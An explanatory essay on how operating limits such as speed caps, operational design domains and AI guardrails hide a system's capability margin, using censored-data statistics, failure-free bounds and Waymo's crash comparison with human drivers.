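# How operating restrictions hide the true size of a system's capability margin

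## What a capability margin is and how a limit can hide it

A capability margin is the amount by which what a system can do exceeds what its task demands, or what another system can do. Engineers want to know this margin for cars and aircraft, and evaluators want to know it for AI models, but they often can't work it out from past performance because the system has always operated under a limit. For example, suppose one self-driving car can drive safely on a certain road at up to 40 mph and another at up to 90, but their makers hold both to 30. After each has driven at 30 for a year without trouble, their logs match, and nobody can tell from them which car had 10 mph to spare and which had 60.

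### Capability, demand and comparator

Capability here means the hardest version of a task that a system handles reliably in a stated set-up. For the cars, it is a speed. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses the example of a program that solves mazes. An evaluator can report the share of a set of mazes that the program solved, or the largest maze it reliably solves. A margin needs a quantity like the largest size, which should stay the same when easier mazes are swapped in, while the share changes.

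Demand is the difficulty of the task, measured on the same scale as capability. A comparator is anything else we compare the system with, usually a human. The capability margin is the system's capability minus either the demand or the comparator's capability, and it can be negative.

Other fields use the same subtraction. Electricity companies calculate a reserve margin, which Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Reserve Margin* defines as net production capability minus the maximum load at peak demand. The psychologist Ray Fuller proposed a similar model for road safety in 2000. As Zhou, Carballo and colleagues (2025) explain it in *From Concept to Representation*, driving stays safe only while the driver's capability meets or exceeds the demand of the moment, whether the driver is a tired human or an automated system in a situation its designers did not plan for. They also warn that neither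 capability nor demand has a standard numerical definition. Most real capabilities have no unit as simple as miles per hour.

A system's margin over a task is different from its margin over humans. Suppose a careful human can drive the same road safely at 60. On a task that demands 30, the slower car has a margin of +10 over the task and −20 against the human, so it is good enough for the task but worse than a person. On a task that demands 100, the faster car has a margin of −10 over the task and +30 over the human, so it fails even though it is better than a person. "Superhuman" and "good enough" therefore need separate evidence. If the human also keeps to 30, the human's log will match those of the two cars.

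When a task requires more than one ability, the margin has to be calculated separately for each one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate large language models (AI systems that produce text) and test questions on the same 18 scales. In their toy example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The margins are +1, −2, +3 and +2. Zhou and colleagues predict failure because the second ability falls short and the surplus in the others can't make up for it. Adding the margins together would give +4 and lead to a prediction of success.

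### The simplest model of a limit

The two cars fit a one-line formula:

observed performance = min(capability, limit)

The log holds whichever number is smaller. Raising the limit shows what the formula does.

| Speed limit (mph) | Log of the car that can do 40 | Log of the car that can do 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 40 | 90 |

At a limit of 50, the two cars' logs differ, and the slower car's log shows its top speed. The faster car's log still shows only the limit, and it will not show that car's top speed until the limit rises past 90.

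A log that sits at the limit therefore shows only that capability is at least 30, so the margin over any demand is at least 30 minus that demand. For a task that demands 25, the margin is at least +5, so it must be positive. For a road where the traffic demands 60, the margin is at least −30, so it could be negative or positive. The true margin is −20 for one car and +30 for the other.

The same formula applies to a shop's sales, which equal the smaller of what customers wanted and what was in stock. Customers' demand here corresponds to the cars' capability. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, point out that if past stock never reached the highest possible demand, the shop cannot distinguish between patterns of demand that differ only above the stock level, however many more days of such sales it records.

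The formula assumes that a system always goes as fast as it can, but systems mostly don't. Research in Fuller's tradition finds that drivers use about as much of their capability as the situation requires. A car doing 22 in heavy traffic doesn't necessarily have a ceiling of 22, so a more accurate formula takes the smallest of capability, limit and demand. The formula also assumes that a system stops at its own ceiling. If a car can safely do 40 but does not detect that ceiling, it will try to do 50 under a limit of 50, and the log will show a crash instead of a speed of 40.

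### What restrictions limit

The operating envelope is the set of conditions, actions, outputs and resources within which somebody permits a system to work. A restriction is any rule or mechanism that keeps the system inside it. Restrictions differ in what they limit:

- Conditions: a driverless taxi carries passengers only in one mapped district, and not in snow.
- Size of action: a governor caps a car's speed, or flight-control software stops a pilot from raising the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) past a set value.
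- Outputs: a guardrail, meaning a safeguard that refuses, reroutes or weakens an AI model's response, blocks a request for help with making a nerve agent.
- Resources: an examiner gives an AI model one hour, a fixed computing budget and no web search.

For automated cars, the limits on operating conditions are officially called the operational design domain (ODD). The engineering standard J3016 defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including geography, time of day and features of the road. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) adds that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the ODD. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the car will fail there, and the edge of the ODD may be far from the edge of what the car can do. The same is true of speed limits and guardrails. People choose where to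 set these limits, and their reasons may include test results, a law, a lawyer's caution or a lack of tests.

### What restrictions do to the record

One possibility is that the case never occurs. The taxi that stays home when it snows has no snow record, good or bad.

In other situations, the case does occur but the score is capped. A test that is too easy caps scores just as a speed limit holds the cars to 30. Burden points out that two systems that both score 99% may differ in capability if the test cannot separate strong performers.

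Some guardrails also hide a model's capability by passing risky requests to a fallback model, a weaker AI model that replies in place of the stronger one. The logged reply is then evidence about the weaker model, just as a test car's driving after a safety driver takes over is evidence about the driver.

Even when the right system answers, a safeguard can weaken its response. For example, an AI model might answer a chemistry question in general terms and leave out the quantities. A reader who sees only the reply cannot tell whether the model was unable to provide them or the safeguard kept them out.

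Analysts can find a gap in the conditions if they look for it, and capped scores cluster at one value, but substituted and weakened answers look like ordinary performance. Unless the log records when the guardrail intervened, analysts will average those answers in with the rest, and the resulting figure won't accurately describe either the model or the guardrail.

### Surplus or shortfall

A limit can hide a shortfall as well as a surplus. People tend to assume that a restricted system has hidden strength, but the formula doesn't support this. On the road where traffic moves at 60 mph, the 30 mph limit hides the slower car's shortfall exactly as well as the faster car's surplus. Similarly, a car that has never been driven in winter has no record to show whether it would cope with ice or slide off the first icy bend.

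A tight limit doesn't prove that a system is weak either, because early in development it mostly reflects how little anyone yet knows about the system. Heyn and colleagues describe developers who restrict automated driving to places such as factory sites, harbours and mines, hoping to apply the lessons in wider settings. One practitioner they interviewed described starting with a small operational design domain (ODD), learning what the system could do, and then widening the ODD.

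A latent capability is something a system could do if somebody lifted a restriction or improved the test set-up, but which does not appear in the record. For AI models, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and as absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. A capability missing from the record could be either, and finding out which takes some kind of intervention rather than more observations under the same conditions.

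### Two questions about one system

One can reasonably ask both how well the restricted system does its job and what it could do without the restriction, and the answers can be very different.

Users care mainly about the restricted system. A passenger in a taxi that never exceeds 30 has no practical interest in how it would behave at 70. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in use, describes a deployment decision as "a decision about a system, not about a model." The system people use includes the controls around the model, which can contain a failure before it hurts anyone. Harm can also occur without a technical failure, for example through misuse.

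What a system can do without its limits matters to anyone who plans to widen them or worries that they may fail or be removed. A guardrail doesn't protect anyone from the model's full capabilities if a determined user can get around it. Evaluators therefore sometimes relax safeguards to observe behaviour that the safeguards would suppress. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that this creates additional risks, since AI systems can cause harm during the evaluation itself.

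Weapons engineers faced the same two questions and found that their colleagues used the word "margin" for both. *A Framework and Taxonomy for the Design and Analysis of Margins* (Newcomer and Bierbaum, 2016) separates performance margin from design margin. It was written at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs components for American nuclear weapons. To measure performance margin, testers keep every input and environmental condition within the required range, look for the worst combination, and compare the component's output there with the output it needs. To measure design margin, they push the conditions beyond the required range to find where the component fails.

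Their required range sets out what a component must withstand, whereas an operating envelope sets out what it may do. But their reasons for looking beyond the range apply to both. Requirements change late in development or after delivery, the people who wrote them may have been unsure, and parts age. They also admit that testers usually push one condition at a time, although conditions interact. For example, heat can raise both the voltage that reaches a safety switch and the resistance inside it. A design margin measured for temperature alone may shrink when something else goes wrong at the same time.

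Evidence of how a system performs under a restriction is a poor guide to how it would perform without it, and vice versa. A year without incidents at 30 mph is good evidence that passengers will be safe at 30, but very poor evidence that raising the limit to 70 would be safe. In the other direction, a demonstration that a model without its guardrails can write working attack software does not establish that customers can get such software out of the released product.

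### Why "true capability" needs a stated set-up

Even the unrestricted figure holds only under certain conditions. The faster car's 90 mph depended on the road, which was presumably dry, on decent tyres, and on the accident rate that somebody was willing to call safe.

That last item matters more than people expect. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, explains that they set a model's ability at the level of difficulty where it has a 50% chance of success. This convention is sensible for comparing language models but would be terrible for brakes. Sandia's engineers instead ask what share of units will meet the requirement, and with what confidence. *An Overview of QMU at Sandia* (Miller, 2015) gives an example of this approach, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The requirement is 9 and the best estimate of performance near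 the bottom of the range is 9.35, a margin of +0.35. The uncertainty is 0.38, so at 95% confidence the estimate drops to 8.97, below the requirement. Whether the component has a margin therefore depends on how sure one wants to be.

Evaluators of AI models have to choose what counts as the system. They rarely test a model alone, and usually run it inside software that feeds it tasks, gives it tools and lets it retry. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites experiments in which pass rates varied about fourfold when researchers kept one leading model and changed only this software. A claim that a model solves 20% or 80% of a set of problems is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what software it ran in. The choice of problems matters as much. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on less demanding reasoning tests and below 15% on harder ones, with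 no change in its ability.

Small details of a test can have the same effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (the behavior seen on one occasion under particular constraints). A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she did not understand the wording of the question. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant competence. Comparisons with people are also often unequal. The people get instructions and practice rounds and the model gets neither, so its measured margin over humans partly reflects the difference in preparation.

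Evaluators can't solve this problem by lifting every restriction, because every test still has limited time, computing power and tools. In practice, "unrestricted" means that the evaluator removed certain named limits and left others in place. The usefulness of the result depends largely on how well the evaluator records which limits were removed and which remained.

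## What capped and missing observations can and cannot prove

Statisticians call a capped measurement a censored observation. An example is a 30 in the log of a car held to 30 mph. If every case beyond the limit is missing, so that an analyst can't count them, the data are truncated. Censoring is the milder problem because the analyst still knows how often the system reached the limit.

### How each distorts an average

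Suppose two cars drive the same five stretches of road under a 30 mph limit. One is steady, with a top safe speed between 26 and 38 mph on every stretch. The other is uneven, poor on two stretches and very good on three.

| | Steady car | Uneven car | Uneven car's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 26, 29, 32, 35, 38 (average 32) | 16, 24, 40, 55, 75 (average 42) | +10 |
| Censored log | 26, 29, 30, 30, 30 (average 29) | 16, 24, 30, 30, 30 (average 26) | −3 |
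| Truncated log | 26, 29 (average 27.5) | 16, 24 (average 20) | −7.5 |

The uneven car is 10 mph faster on average, but in the censored log it averages 3 mph slower, because the cap lowers its good results and leaves its bad ones unchanged. Truncating the log makes the comparison even worse. To do this, an analyst would delete every stretch on which the limit held the car back, perhaps on the grounds that those entries describe the limit and not the car.

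Both logs understate what these cars can do, but a record overstates a system's ability when the missing cases are the hard ones. For example, a taxi that fails on 1 in 1,000 dry trips and 1 in 10 snowy ones, but never operates in snow, will have 1 failure per 1,000 trips on its record. An identical taxi that makes 5% of its trips in snow will have about 6 per 1,000, so it will look six times worse. Comparisons of Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers have to account for the same problem.

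### Estimating what lies behind a cap

The standard tool for censored data is Tobit regression, which the economist James Tobin devised in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods. Many households spent nothing, which put their figures at the lower limit of zero. Tobin's model assumes a hidden variable that can take values beyond the limit. For the cars, that variable is the speed each could have reached on a given stretch.

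The analyst first assumes a formula for the hidden variable. For example, speed might rise in a straight line with road width, plus random scatter that follows a bell curve of constant width. An uncapped entry of 24 then contributes the height of the curve at 24, and a capped entry contributes the whole area of the curve beyond 30. The analyst picks the line and curve width that make the full set of entries most probable. Simpler methods do worse. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) points out that ordinary regression on capped numbers gives biased estimates, and that recording only whether each entry hit the limit discards the rest of the information.

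In a hypothetical log of 1,000 stretches, half the entries are at 30, 16% are below 20, and the slower half is shaped like the lower half of a bell curve. In a bell curve, 16% of cases lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, so the curve that fits this log must have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The plain average of the log is about 26, while the Tobit estimate of the car's average capability is 30. The fitted curve implies that the car could exceed 40 on 16% of stretches and 50 on about 2%.

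Nothing in the log is above 30, so those last figures come entirely from the assumption that the curve is symmetrical. The log would be the same if the car could do exactly 31 on every capped stretch, which would make its true average about 26.5, or if it could do 90 on all of them, which would make the average about 56.

More data of the same kind would not help. Ordinary regression copes with many kinds of scatter, but *Generalized M-Estimation in Censored Regression Model under Endogeneity* (2023) explains that Tobit estimates are inconsistent when the scatter is not normal (bell-shaped). This means they can stay wrong however large the sample grows. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018) raises the same concern about applying Tobit models to scores that hit a ceiling.

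Analysts can partly test the assumptions. *Testing identifying assumptions in Tobit Models* (2024) describes a check from 1981 that compares the share of uncapped entries with the share the fitted model predicts. A mismatch is good reason to distrust the model, but a match is weaker evidence in its favor because it only shows that the curve fits the observed data. Extreme-value extrapolation, which uses curves designed for tails, also has to assume that the curve continues beyond the observed data.

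A Tobit model can still work when the scatter doesn't follow the bell curve it assumes. In a simulation in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021), the hidden variable was spread almost evenly, yet a Tobit model fitted to 50,000 observations recovered the right answer almost exactly. The model included a second variable related to the hidden one, which let it combine many bell curves to approximate a different shape. But the censoring in that simulation hid the middle of the distribution and left data on both sides, whereas a speed cap leaves no data above the cap to constrain the fitted curve.

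### What a record without failures shows

Safety records often contain no failures. If a system fails on a share p of its trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n passes about 30. This approximation is called the "rule of three". For 100,000 trips without a failure, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000.

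The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

The bound is also a ceiling, not an estimate. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can overstate how often some of these occur. The rule works for subgroups too, though the bound is often much higher because there are fewer observations. If only 600 of the 100,000 trips took place in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain is 3/600, or 1 in 200.

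*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to this kind of calculation. The tests must be independent, every failure must be detectable, and the mix of test cases must match the mix in real use. The paper's main example is the protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At the British power station Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so 5,000 tests are enough.

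Independence is plausible for the protection system because it normally resets after each shutdown. It is less plausible for a taxi that passes the same junction a hundred times a week, although *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to allow for doubt about independence. Operating restrictions mainly violate the condition about the mix of cases.

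### When some trips never reach the record

Say that 5% of the trips customers want lie outside the operating envelope because of snow. The failure rate over all wanted trips is then

overall rate = 0.95 × rate inside + 0.05 × rate outside

The 100,000 clean trips put the rate inside the envelope at no more than 0.00003. They don't limit the rate outside it, which could be anything from 0 to 1 without a further assumption. The upper bound on the overall rate is therefore 0.95 × 0.00003 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%. That is more than 1,600 times the bound inside the envelope, and a billion more clean trips in dry weather would not bring it below 5%.

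An analyst can bound a result by filling in the missing outcomes first with the best possible value and then with the worst. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who brought the idea into causal inference in 1990. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that, for a probability, the distance between the two results equals the share of missing cases. The statistician William Cochran had applied the same method to surveys in 1953, but according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), he abandoned it because the results were often so conservative.

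Anyone who wants a tighter bound without testing in snow has to assume something about snow:

| Assumption about trips outside the envelope | Upper bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.003% |
| At most 1 in 100 fails | 0.053% |
| They fail at most 100 times as often as trips inside | 0.018% |
| They fail as often as trips inside | 0.003% |

The last row is the usual assumption that data are "missing at random". *Coping with Inductive Risk* warns that this assumption may greatly reduce credibility, and here it would be hard to believe, since the operator probably left out snow because snow is difficult. The assumptions in the middle rows are easier to defend, but they still need support, for instance from tests on a snowy track.

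Manski bounds also need a largest possible value, which exists for failure rates but not for top speeds. For the car with half its entries at 30, the lower bound on average capability is 26 and there is no upper bound. If everyone agrees that no car could exceed 100 on those roads, the upper bound is 61. The Tobit estimate of 30 is near the bottom of that range.

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) raises a different complaint, that researchers who report only the bounds can hide what the data establish. A taxi firm with just 1,000 clean trips would get an overall bound of 5.3%, hardly different from 5.0%, although its evidence about dry weather is a hundred times weaker. It makes sense to report the bound for trips inside the envelope next to the overall one.

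In causal inference, the missing snow is a failure of overlap, also called positivity. Overlap means that every relevant kind of case had some chance of entering the record under each option the analyst wants to compare. When it holds, the analyst can correct for a mismatch between past and future cases by reweighting the record. If snowy trips made up 1% of the log and will make up 5% of future trips, the analyst can give each snowy trip five times its normal weight and each dry trip slightly less than its normal weight. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of reweighting when existing tests don't match the expected conditions of use. If the log has no snowy trips, the analyst has none to reweight. A guardrail that sends risky requests to a fallback model leaves the same gap in the stronger model's record.

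*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) deals with decisions that an earlier policy never took. One option is to fill in the missing outcomes with extreme values, which gives Manski's bounds. Another is to assume that outcomes change smoothly with conditions, so that results in light snow limit what could happen in slightly heavier snow. This assumption helps most near the edge of the operating envelope.

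Thin overlap is nearly as bad as none. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a case with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five kinds of emergency, one of which got only 6 tests. If real emergencies follow the same mix, the 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.001. If the kind with 6 tests makes up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 0.040. Adding 300 tests of that kind lowers it to about 0.0022, so a small number of tests of the right kind removes most of the increase. Their method treats a kind of emergency with no tests as though the system failed every time, which gives the same 5% for the taxi.

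### Correlations inside a selected group

Restrictions also distort evidence about how well one measurement predicts another. If a company lets a software version onto the road only when it scores well in simulation, its road data will cover only a narrow range of simulator scores. Within that range, the scores may barely correlate with road performance, even if the simulator would predict it well across all versions. It would be a mistake to conclude that the simulator is useless. Psychologists know this mistake from school and university admissions, where the weak candidates are missing from the data. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago.

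The psychologist Robert Thorndike's correction for this range restriction is

r_c = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

where r is the correlation in the selected group and u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those selected.

With r = 0.3 and u = 2, the corrected correlation is about 0.53. If road performance is measured in units of its standard deviation within the selected group, it rises by 0.3 on average for each standard deviation of simulator score in that group, and the scatter that the score doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Among all candidates, the standard deviation of the scores is twice as large, so the explained part of road performance has a standard deviation of 0.6 and a variance of 0.36. Adding the unexplained 0.91 gives a total variance of 1.27 and a standard deviation of about 1.13, so the correlation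 is 0.6 divided by 1.13, or about 0.53.

Extending the calculation beyond the selected group requires two assumptions. The first is linearity, meaning that the slope of 0.3 also holds for the rejected versions. This fails if performance is nearly flat above the pass mark and drops sharply below it. The second is constant variance, which fails if weak versions also behave more erratically. If the unexplained scatter among all candidates had twice the standard deviation found in the selected group, its variance would be 3.64 and the total would be 4. The true correlation would then be 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, and the increase produced by the correction would be spurious.

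Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, report that correlations corrected with the formula are usually less biased than uncorrected ones, even when its assumptions are somewhat wrong, though accuracy drops as selection gets stricter. In their simulations of pass-or-fail outcomes, filling in the missing results many times from a model fitted to the observed ones worked better than the formula. Both methods need a record of whatever the selection was based on. If engineers also rejected versions on an unrecorded hunch, the data to correct for it don't exist.

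The ratio u is another weak point. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* stresses that it requires an accurate spread for the right reference population, which few of the primary studies on IQ and job performance report. Even a correct figure of 0.53 describes only how closely scores track performance, not the failure rate of a version that never left the simulator.

### Carrying evidence to a new environment

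Engineers usually know more about a system than its record, such as how it was built and perhaps how the new environment compares with the old one. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior probability for every possible failure rate, then combines it with the record. But nobody knows enough to justify a complete prior, so some of its details have to be invented, and when the record contains no failures, those details can determine the answer.

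Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the engineer can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value". She then calculates the result under the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others at City, University of London did much of the work on the method.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate in the United States was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. With a pessimistic prior, engineers who start out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people need 69 million miles, while those who start out only 10% confident need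 476 million. The prior is pessimistic because it puts all of the remaining doubt at a rate that only just fails the requirement, which takes the most fatality-free miles to rule out.

Zhao and colleagues then moved the car from City A to City B. This requires a second belief, the engineers' confidence that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. After 69 million clean miles in City A, the requirement for City B is as follows.

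| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the required driving. At 80% confidence, City B requires more miles than City A did, despite all the driving already done. This is because the engineers began with a strong belief about the car's safety in City A but have only a weaker belief linking City B to it.

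Beyond a certain point, each extra clean mile in City A raises the number of clean miles needed in City B. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. It happens because the pessimistic prior includes a scenario in which City A is extremely safe for the car and City B is not safe enough. Clean miles in City A don't count against that scenario, so it becomes relatively more likely as they eliminate others.

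*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the related case of a new system that replaces an old one. Suppose the old system's failure rate is exactly 0.00003, and an assessor is 95% confident that the new system is no worse. Before the new system is tested, its worst-case expected failure rate is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.00003), or about 5%. This matches the taxi's Manski bound, because a 5% chance that the system always fails adds as much to the expected failure rate as failure on all of the 5% of trips with unknown outcomes.

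So much depends on whether anyone can justify high confidence in "no worse". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give the example of a stress test. If the test contains the same kinds of demand as real use, but the difficult kinds occur more often, the failure rate in real use should be no higher than in the test. Some doubt remains because the engineers may have misjudged which demands are difficult. Under the stricter IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this wastes relevant information.

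How much information is at stake depends on the case. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that had driven in a city through the winter and would next drive there in summer. Because difficult scenarios made up 14% of the winter mix and 9% of the summer mix, they set their confidence that the car would do no worse in summer at 90%. In their numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth about 120 clean summer ones, and the benefit levelled off as winter evidence accumulated.

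The record may also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that overrides a car's planned move when it detects danger. If the log counts the monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims. And when the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the log can't show what would have happened without the braking, so the analyst has to estimate it with a model.

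Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, used the same approach to predict how long a clean record will last. If engineers are 90% confident at the start that a system has no dangerous design faults, then after any clean period they can be 94% confident of a further clean period five times as long. Bishop and colleagues find such a strong starting belief plausible for a simple emergency-braking monitor in a factory or mine, but generally not for the full software of a car in traffic. They note that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was expensively verified, yet was certain to destroy the rocket. The prediction also assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes, so it no longer applies once the operator widens the operating envelope.

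In the stress-test and winter-driving examples, evidence from a harder environment is applied to an easier one. Operating restrictions usually require the reverse, because companies start on easy roads in good weather and want to move to harder conditions. Engineers then have little reason to believe that the new environment is no worse. In the two-city model, if they start with 90% confidence that the car is safe in City A and have 10% confidence or less that City B is no worse, the guaranteed confidence for City B is zero, however many clean miles the car drives in either city. To raise it, they need a separate reason to trust the car in City B, such as tests of the conditions that City A lacks.

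## Speed limits and service areas for self-driving cars

The operator of a driverless taxi usually limits which streets it may use, how fast it may go and in what weather it may drive. Together these limits make up the taxi's operational design domain (ODD), and each leaves a different kind of gap in its driving record.

### How an operational design domain works

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats an operational design domain (ODD) as a list of statements about the car and its surroundings that must all be true wherever the car is. In Shakeri's example, the car may drive only on motorways, only where pedestrians are prohibited and only up to 60 km/h, the same cap as in the first version of UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. Such a list permits any condition it doesn't mention, so the car in this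 example remains within its ODD in heavy rain.

An operator can enforce some restrictions before the trip starts. The booking app rejects destinations outside the mapped area, the route planner leaves out certain roads, and the driving software caps the speed. Other restrictions depend on conditions that can change during the trip, such as snowfall, so the car has to check them as it drives.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of automated trucks that may drive on motorways and slip roads, except in heavy snow. If heavy snow starts to fall, the truck must measure it correctly, recognize that it has left its operational design domain (ODD), and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a truck that misjudges the snowfall will keep driving in weather it was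 not designed for. Loba and colleagues therefore suggest that operators track how often the system misses heavy snow and how often a manoeuvre ends with the vehicle in a safe state.

A mapped boundary truncates the data, because trips beyond it never happen, while a speed cap censors the data, because trips happen but don't show how the car would have handled higher speeds. When a self-driving truck makes a safe stop in snow, its log shows how well it pulled over but not how it would have driven on. If the truck fails to detect the snow, its log will contain a snowy trip labelled as a clear one.

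Most of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to describe a second zone, beyond the ODD, where the system performs worse but is still safe.

### What a speed cap hides

A car that has to stop for an obstacle travels at full speed until the driver or software reacts, and then brakes:

distance = v t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Suppose a machine and a human both brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and the machine reacts in 0.5 seconds and the human in 1.5 seconds. These values are assumed, not measured from a particular car or driver.

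| Speed | Machine stops in | Human stops in | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 14.5 m | 25.7 m | 11.2 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 74.8 m | 103.9 m | 29.1 m |

The machine's lead is the distance the car covers in the extra second a human takes to react, so it grows in proportion to speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and faster reactions don't shorten it. Between 25 and 65 mph, the machine's lead grows by a factor of 2.6, but the clear view the car needs grows fivefold, from about 15 m to about 75 m.

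A record made at 25 mph therefore understates the benefit of fast reactions. Suppose that at each speed, an obstacle stands exactly where the machine would come to rest, so the machine avoids a collision. At 25 mph, a human driver hits the obstacle at full speed, before starting to brake. At 65 mph, the human brakes late and hits it at about 45 mph, with more than three times the energy.

The same record hides weak long-range sensing. If one car reliably detects obstacles at 40 m and another at 150 m, both can easily stop in time at 25 mph, and their logs will look the same. By the formula, however, the first car can stop within its sensing range only at speeds up to about 46 mph, and the second at up to about 95 mph. If the first car is travelling at 65 mph when it detects a stopped lorry 40 m ahead, it will hit the lorry at about 49 mph.

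Weather affects stopping distance as much as speed does. On ice, where deceleration might be only 1 m/s², a car needs about 68 m to stop from 25 mph, nearly as much as it needs from 65 mph on a dry road. Driving only on dry streets at 25 mph therefore provides little evidence of how the car would perform on ice or freeways.

Driving also requires more than being able to stop in time. A car may detect a row of traffic cones 150 m away and still fail to recognize that the lane behind them is closed.

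### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had about 180 crashes involving an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the same comparison, they had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

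Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because, the company says, its freeway mileage is still too small for a statistical comparison. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. If the 271.3 million miles include some freeway driving, it makes little difference to the reported reduction. If 5% of the miles were on freeways and every crash happened on a surface street, the reduction would still be about 81%.

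Location matters much more. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints Waymo's finding that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Waymo therefore uses crash data from the counties where it operates and reweights them to match where its cars drive within each county.

Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the center and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the center, their average is 3. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving there should be compared with a reweighted human rate of 5. If the fleet has 1 injury crash per million miles, its rate is 80% lower than 5 and 67% lower than the unadjusted average of 3. Waymo added this reweighting in October 2024, seven weeks after it first published the comparison, according to its release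 notes (Waymo, 2025).

The choice of comparator also explains much of the difference between cities:

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies across cities by a factor of less than two, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three. Waymo's crash rate is higher in Atlanta than in Phoenix, but its margin over human drivers looks larger in Atlanta because the human benchmark is much higher there.

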